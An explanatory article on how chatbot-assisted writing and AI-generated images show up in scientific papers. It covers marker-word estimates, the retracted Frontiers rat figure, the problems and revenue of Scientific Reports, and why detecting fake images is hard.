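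Even that is a minimum, because a chatbot doesn't put "these" in every text. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore searched for any word from a large set, chosen so that almost every text a chatbot had edited would contain at least one. The method gives an estimate of 19% of biomedical papers for 2023, more than ten times Gray's first estimate, though his covered all fields.

The method's weak point is its prediction of how people would have written without chatbots, and errors in that prediction matter more when the marker words are common. In a smaller set used to compare countries, the share of papers with at least one marker word rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025, which gives an estimate of 68%. If human habits alone had raised the share to 88%, the same formula would give about 58%. If authors avoid the words, the estimate would be too low instead. The group doesn't know which effect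 is stronger, but points to a Wiley survey from mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents used AI for writing assistance.

So the 89% figure is probably about right as the share of papers with some AI-assisted wording, not as the share of text written by AI. One edited paragraph can be enough for a paper to be counted, and the median paper in the sample has more than 5,000 words. In random 255-word passages from December 2025, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

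Delgado Vázquez had told El País that he would like to see where the authors who used the unusual words came from. Holzwarth and colleagues put the 2025 share at 70% for Spain and 28% for the United Kingdom, and at 37% for mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for all others. The difference fits Delgado Vázquez's account of ChatGPT as a language aid, but it doesn't show that authors used it only for that purpose.

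### Do marker words still work?

The best-known words have become unreliable signs of AI-generated text. Gray notes that several of them suddenly became less common in new preprints from March and April 2024, just as studies like his were getting attention. El País published its own list in the same weeks. "Delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, according to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), which attributes the drop to both newer models and public awareness. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) finds that this rise and fall has been much more common among style words since chatbots arrived than in earlier years, and suggests that people may be adapting to detection.

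Less famous words kept becoming more common, so Gray switched to "crucial", "additionally" and "valuable" for his second estimate. Searches for long lists of marker words still detect a large change. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), a study of 1.8 million articles, found that 33.0% of abstracts contained at least one marker word before ChatGPT's release and 54.4% did afterwards. "Delve" was rare in the abstracts throughout.

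Any list of suspicious words needs regular updating, though, because each generation of models tends to use different words. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that newer models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek favour "via" and "beyond" in titles, and that a clear excess of both words appeared in real titles only in 2025. Both are also ordinary words in human titles, so they are even weaker evidence than "meticulous" that a particular author used AI.

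Gray thinks some authors may have dropped the publicised words because they realised the words were bad style, and others because they wanted to hide that they had used a chatbot. Word counts can't distinguish between these reasons, but so few authors disclose using a chatbot that he suspects at least some are concealing it.

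## AI images that passed peer review: the rat figure and Scientific Reports

The AI-generated rat that El País mentioned in April 2024 came from a review article in *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology*. Researchers in China had published the article on 13 February that year. It covered how a chemical signalling pathway controls the stem cells that produce sperm. One figure showed an upright rat, partly cut open, with genitals larger than the rest of its body. The labels included "testtomcels", "dissilced" and "dck". The article's other figures, of cells and signalling molecules, contained more invented words.

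Frontiers allowed AI-generated figures if authors disclosed them and checked that they were accurate. The authors had disclosed that they made the images with Midjourney, but they had plainly failed to check them for accuracy.

According to Frontiers, one reviewer objected to the figures and asked for changes, but the authors did not respond and the journal published the article anyway. The publisher said it was investigating why. A reviewer told the news site Vice that he had assessed only the science, and that the pictures were the publisher's responsibility because the authors had credited Midjourney. The editor, at least, should have noticed that the authors had ignored a request.

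Frontiers retracted the article on 16 February, three days after publishing it, because it did not meet the journal's standards of "editorial and scientific rigor". The publisher thanked readers and said that community feedback helps correct the record quickly. That is fair, but readers were doing a check the journal should have done before publication.

The rat figure probably misled nobody. It illustrated a review article with no new experiments, so no result depended on it.

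### The report on Scientific Reports

Ansede wrote about AI images at greater length in *La mayor revista científica del mundo dispara las alarmas* (2026), a report on *Scientific Reports*, the world's largest scientific journal. Springer Nature owns the journal and also publishes *Nature*. El País published the report on 30 November 2026, and the Argentine newspaper La Nación republished it the next day (Ansede, 2026). La Nación's headline has "mamarrachos con IA", roughly AI-made monstrosities, while the original has the milder "chapuzas", or botched jobs.

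The texts differ too. El País's original opening says that the journal "has taken in" about €400 million in seven years and that the US National Library of Medicine has begun investigating its "suspicious" growth. La Nación's version says that the journal "reportedly" took in the money, that Springer Nature disputes how the figure was calculated, and that the library is reviewing whether the journal still meets its quality requirements. Rueda (2026), in *Scientific Reports*, a Spanish summary that draws on El País, also mentions the company's objection. El País therefore probably revised its own text, and the later version is fairer.

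Retraction Watch's *Scientific Reports on hold in PubMed while NLM reevaluates journal* (2026) had already revealed the library's review on 30 October, quoting an email that the journal's chief editor, Rafal Marszalek, wrote ten days earlier. The library had stopped adding the journal's new papers to MEDLINE, its selective index of biomedical journals, and to PubMed Central, its archive of full texts. New papers would therefore not appear in PubMed, the search engine that many medical researchers use to find studies.

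Marszalek told Ansede that the only reason the library gave for the review was the increase in the number of papers. That is consistent with the library's published policy, which provides for a new evaluation when a journal changes significantly, as Retraction Watch notes. The library told El País that it does not comment on individual cases. It can remove a journal that fails its criteria, but a review triggered by growth is not a finding of fraud.

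### Which of the botched papers involved AI images

The clearest case is a study, published in November 2025, that claimed to improve the diagnosis of autism. Its author, a scientist in China, summarised the conclusions in an AI-generated infographic containing "Medical Frymblal" and "Factor Fexcectorn". Ansede writes that the journal retracted the study after "a small scandal", once it emerged that the results were invented. The infographic may well have drawn attention to the study's other faults.

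Rueda lists five more cases under a heading about AI blunders. They differ considerably, and in most of them it is unclear whether AI produced an image.

| Subject of the paper | What was wrong | Did AI make an image? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autism | Infographic with nonexistent words | Yes |
| Ovarian cancer | Erroneous graphs | Yes, according to Rueda |
| Antimicrobial substances | Drawing of a bacterium with a structure that bacteria lack | Unclear |
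| Breast cancer | Invented chemical compounds | Not stated |
| Stroke | Public training data that included photographs of Sylvester Stallone as Rambo | No, the fault was in the data |
| Parkinson's disease | Phrases such as "Parkinson's infection" | No, rewording software produced the phrases |

"Parkinson's infection" is a tortured phrase, and the Rambo photographs were in data that researchers used to train a medical model without looking at it first. Both are embarrassing for a journal, but neither is an AI-generated image.

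The bacterium is probably the one that the integrity sleuth Sholto David had already ridiculed. *Scientific Reports 2025* (David, 2026), a review of the journal's year on the blog For Better Science, describes a 2025 paper on silica nanocomposites with a figure showing mitochondria inside a bacterium. Bacteria do not have mitochondria, which are the structures that release energy in animal and plant cells. One of El País's sources joked that the authors might as well have drawn a frog with wings.

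David does not say that AI drew the figure, and a person who knew little biology could have made the same mistake. The study may also have bigger problems than the drawing. David counted 70 other comments about the study on PubPeer, and alleges that its electron microscope images, spectra and dishes of bacteria are fake. The paper was still on the journal's website when the review appeared in January 2026.

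Springer Nature has stricter rules on images than Frontiers had in 2024. Since 2023 it has barred images made with generative AI from its journals, with narrow exceptions such as images in articles about AI itself. The autism infographic would therefore have broken the rules even if its text had been spelled correctly. Enforcing the ban depends on someone recognising that an image is AI-generated, and anyone who read the infographic's labels could have done so.

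### How much money the papers bring in

*Scientific Reports* charges €2,490 per paper. It began in 2011 with about 200 papers, reached 25,000 a year in 2017 and published about 22,000 in 2023, according to Ansede. The growth that worries the library is therefore mostly recent. David took the figures for 2024 and 2025 from PubMed.

| Year | Papers | Income if every paper paid €2,490 |
| --- | --- | --- |
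| 2023 | about 22,000 | €55 million |
| 2024 | 32,181 | €80 million |
| 2025 | 47,363 | €118 million |

These three years add up to about €253 million. If the journal also published about 22,000 papers a year from 2019 to 2022, the seven-year total at today's price would be roughly €472 million. The report's figure of €400 million, or about €2,100 per paper, is lower, as expected if the journal used to charge less.

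El País linked the estimate to a study from the Scholarly Communications Lab in Canada, *Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access* (2026). Matthias, Schares and colleagues multiplied each journal's list price for each year by the number of papers it published that year. They report totals by publisher, but their data cover individual journals, so someone presumably calculated the figure for *Scientific Reports* from that data.

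Not everyone pays the list price, so this method may overestimate the total. Some authors get a discount or pay nothing, and many universities have agreements that cover the charges in bulk. Matthias and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite an earlier comparison in which list prices were on average 20% higher than the amounts institutions had paid. With that correction, the €400 million becomes about €333 million. Two members of the team also have a financial interest in a lawsuit against four of the publishers they studied, over allegedly unreasonable charges. However, the prices and code are public and the arithmetic is simple, so others can check the estimate.

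So "hundreds of millions" is very likely right as a figure for revenue over seven years. At the price of about $2,690 that Rueda gives, the 2025 papers would have brought in $127 million. That would be more than a fifth of the $575 million that Matthias and colleagues estimate all of Springer Nature's fully open-access journals earned that year.

### Does volume weaken the checks?

Ansede himself argues that "perverse incentives" have "created monsters", since publishers and authors both gain when a journal is less demanding. Rueda quotes a blunter remark from Emilio Delgado of the University of Granada, one of Ansede's regular sources: "A mega-journal is a mega-business". Mega-journals publish thousands of papers a year in many fields, and ask reviewers to judge whether a study is technically sound, with little regard to whether it is new or important. That criterion lets in many dull papers,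 but it should still keep out a figure with a meaningless label like "Medical Frymblal".

Marszalek, the journal's chief editor, told Ansede that its standards "have not changed" and that commercial performance had not motivated any editorial decision.

We can't settle this from the published figures. If a journal lets through one terrible paper for every thousand it publishes, it will print 22 of them in a year with 22,000 papers and 47 in a year with 47,000, so the scandals would more than double with no change in standards. The journal's submission counts and acceptance rates for each year would help, because a rising acceptance rate would count against Marszalek's denial and a steady one would support it.

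Some of the growth may also have come from authors leaving other journals. Matthias and colleagues report that the publisher Wiley closed 19 journals of its Hindawi imprint after paper mills had compromised them, and that output fell at MDPI and Frontiers after scandals and the removal of journals from Web of Science. In a comment on David's article, the pseudonymous sleuth Smut Clyde is "quite confident" that the mills that had swamped Hindawi moved to *Scientific Reports*. The timing is consistent with that, but it is equally consistent with honest authors looking for a safer journal.

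A bad reputation can also cost a publisher money, which complicates the argument about incentives. Matthias and colleagues estimate that Frontiers' income from charges fell by a quarter between 2022 and 2023, the year before the rat figure, and kept falling in 2024. But Wiley's income from open-access journals showed no such disruption after the Hindawi closures. A publisher might reasonably conclude that the risk is worth taking, at least until a database as important as PubMed gets involved.

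Springer Nature has responded to the sleuths mainly by hiring more staff. In late 2024, after David and others signed an open letter accusing the company of failing to protect the literature, its research integrity director, Chris Graf, said it had added almost 200 full-time staff to check papers before publication and to work on its integrity team. David found it hard to believe that quality had improved while the number of papers rose by nearly half.

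David also says that about 40 people work directly on *Scientific Reports*, and that they could check every paper for nonsense if each of them spent 20 minutes a day on it. With 47,363 papers and about 250 working days, each person would check nearly five papers a day, spending a little over four minutes on each. That is enough time to read the labels on an infographic but far too little to find out whether a microscope image is genuine.

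Accounts of how the journal handles complaints differ. When David sent it a link to a PubPeer comment with the overlapping areas of an image marked in colour, an assistant editor asked him to explain the problem and his relationship to the paper. But an anonymous reader of the article, who had reported several manipulated papers to the journal, said it had retracted all of them within two or three months, while other publishers seldom replied. David conceded that the reader might be right, but asked why the journal did not look for such papers itself.

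### What share of the papers is affected

The cases that make headlines are a tiny part of the journal's output. Even if all six in the table had appeared in 2025, they would make up about one in 8,000 of that year's papers.

Rueda counts 535 retractions in the history of Scientific Reports, a third of them in 2026. That is roughly 0.2% of the more than 250,000 papers the journal has published. Papers are retracted for many reasons, and most of these probably have nothing to do with AI. The total also lags behind the problem, since a journal can take years to retract a paper and more than 79,000 of the journal's papers date from 2024 and 2025.

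David had posted "well over 100" comments on papers from 2025, also about 0.2% of the year's output, and had hundreds more waiting. If 400 of the waiting comments were valid, the share would be about 1%. It could be higher, because David had not tried to screen every paper. But a comment doesn't prove misconduct. Several authors replied that they had mixed up images by accident, and the journal corrected some of the papers instead of retracting them.

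None of these figures measures how common AI-generated images are. Most of David's examples involve an older problem, in which the same photograph, or overlapping parts of it, appears under two labels that should refer to different samples.

### Why absurd figures are the easy cases

The rat and the autism infographic became famous because anyone can see what is wrong with them. Convincing fakes go unnoticed, so the known cases are bound to make AI-generated images look cruder than they are. Early image generators drew letters as shapes and couldn't spell reliably, so their labels looked like words but weren't. Newer ones usually spell correctly, and garbled labels may soon be as unreliable a sign of AI as the word "delve".

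A fake laboratory photograph is also more serious than a silly diagram. A microscope image of treated and untreated cells is often the evidence for a finding, not just an illustration of it, so a reader who trusts a fake one may accept a result that nobody obtained. Handley (2026), in *La IA ya puede falsificar imágenes científicas convincentes*, warns that some convincing fakes are already reaching journals.

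People are poor at spotting AI-generated images. In 2024 a group at Jena University Hospital in Germany published a test of this in *Scientific Reports*. The researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make artificial pictures of stained tissue, and asked more than 800 people to tell them from real ones. Participants with experience of such images did better than novices but still could not identify the fakes reliably. A fairly small number of real images was enough to train the generator to make convincing fakes. Image generators have improved since then, so experts may now do worse than they did in this test.

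The software that sleuths use today mostly looks for duplicated images. David found some of the overlapping images with the help of Imagetwin, which searches for repeated areas. This works because people who fake results by hand tend to reuse a real photograph, perhaps after rotating or cropping it. An image generator can make a new picture for every sample, leaving no duplicates to find. That would also weaken the method that Richardson's group at Northwestern used to connect more than 2,000 articles through their shared images.

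Other programs look for the statistical traces that generators leave in an image. Even a good one would be hard to use on a journal of this size. Suppose that 1% of the 47,363 papers from 2025 contained a fake image, and that a program detected 95% of those papers and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest. It would find about 450 of the 474 papers with fakes but also flag about 469 without any, so slightly more than half of the authors under suspicion would be innocent.

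An editor could cite such a result when asking for the original microscope files, but not as grounds for retraction. Honest authors should usually be able to supply those files, along with the other images from the same session, but requesting and examining them takes staff time. Handley says convincing fakes may also lead readers to doubt genuine images.
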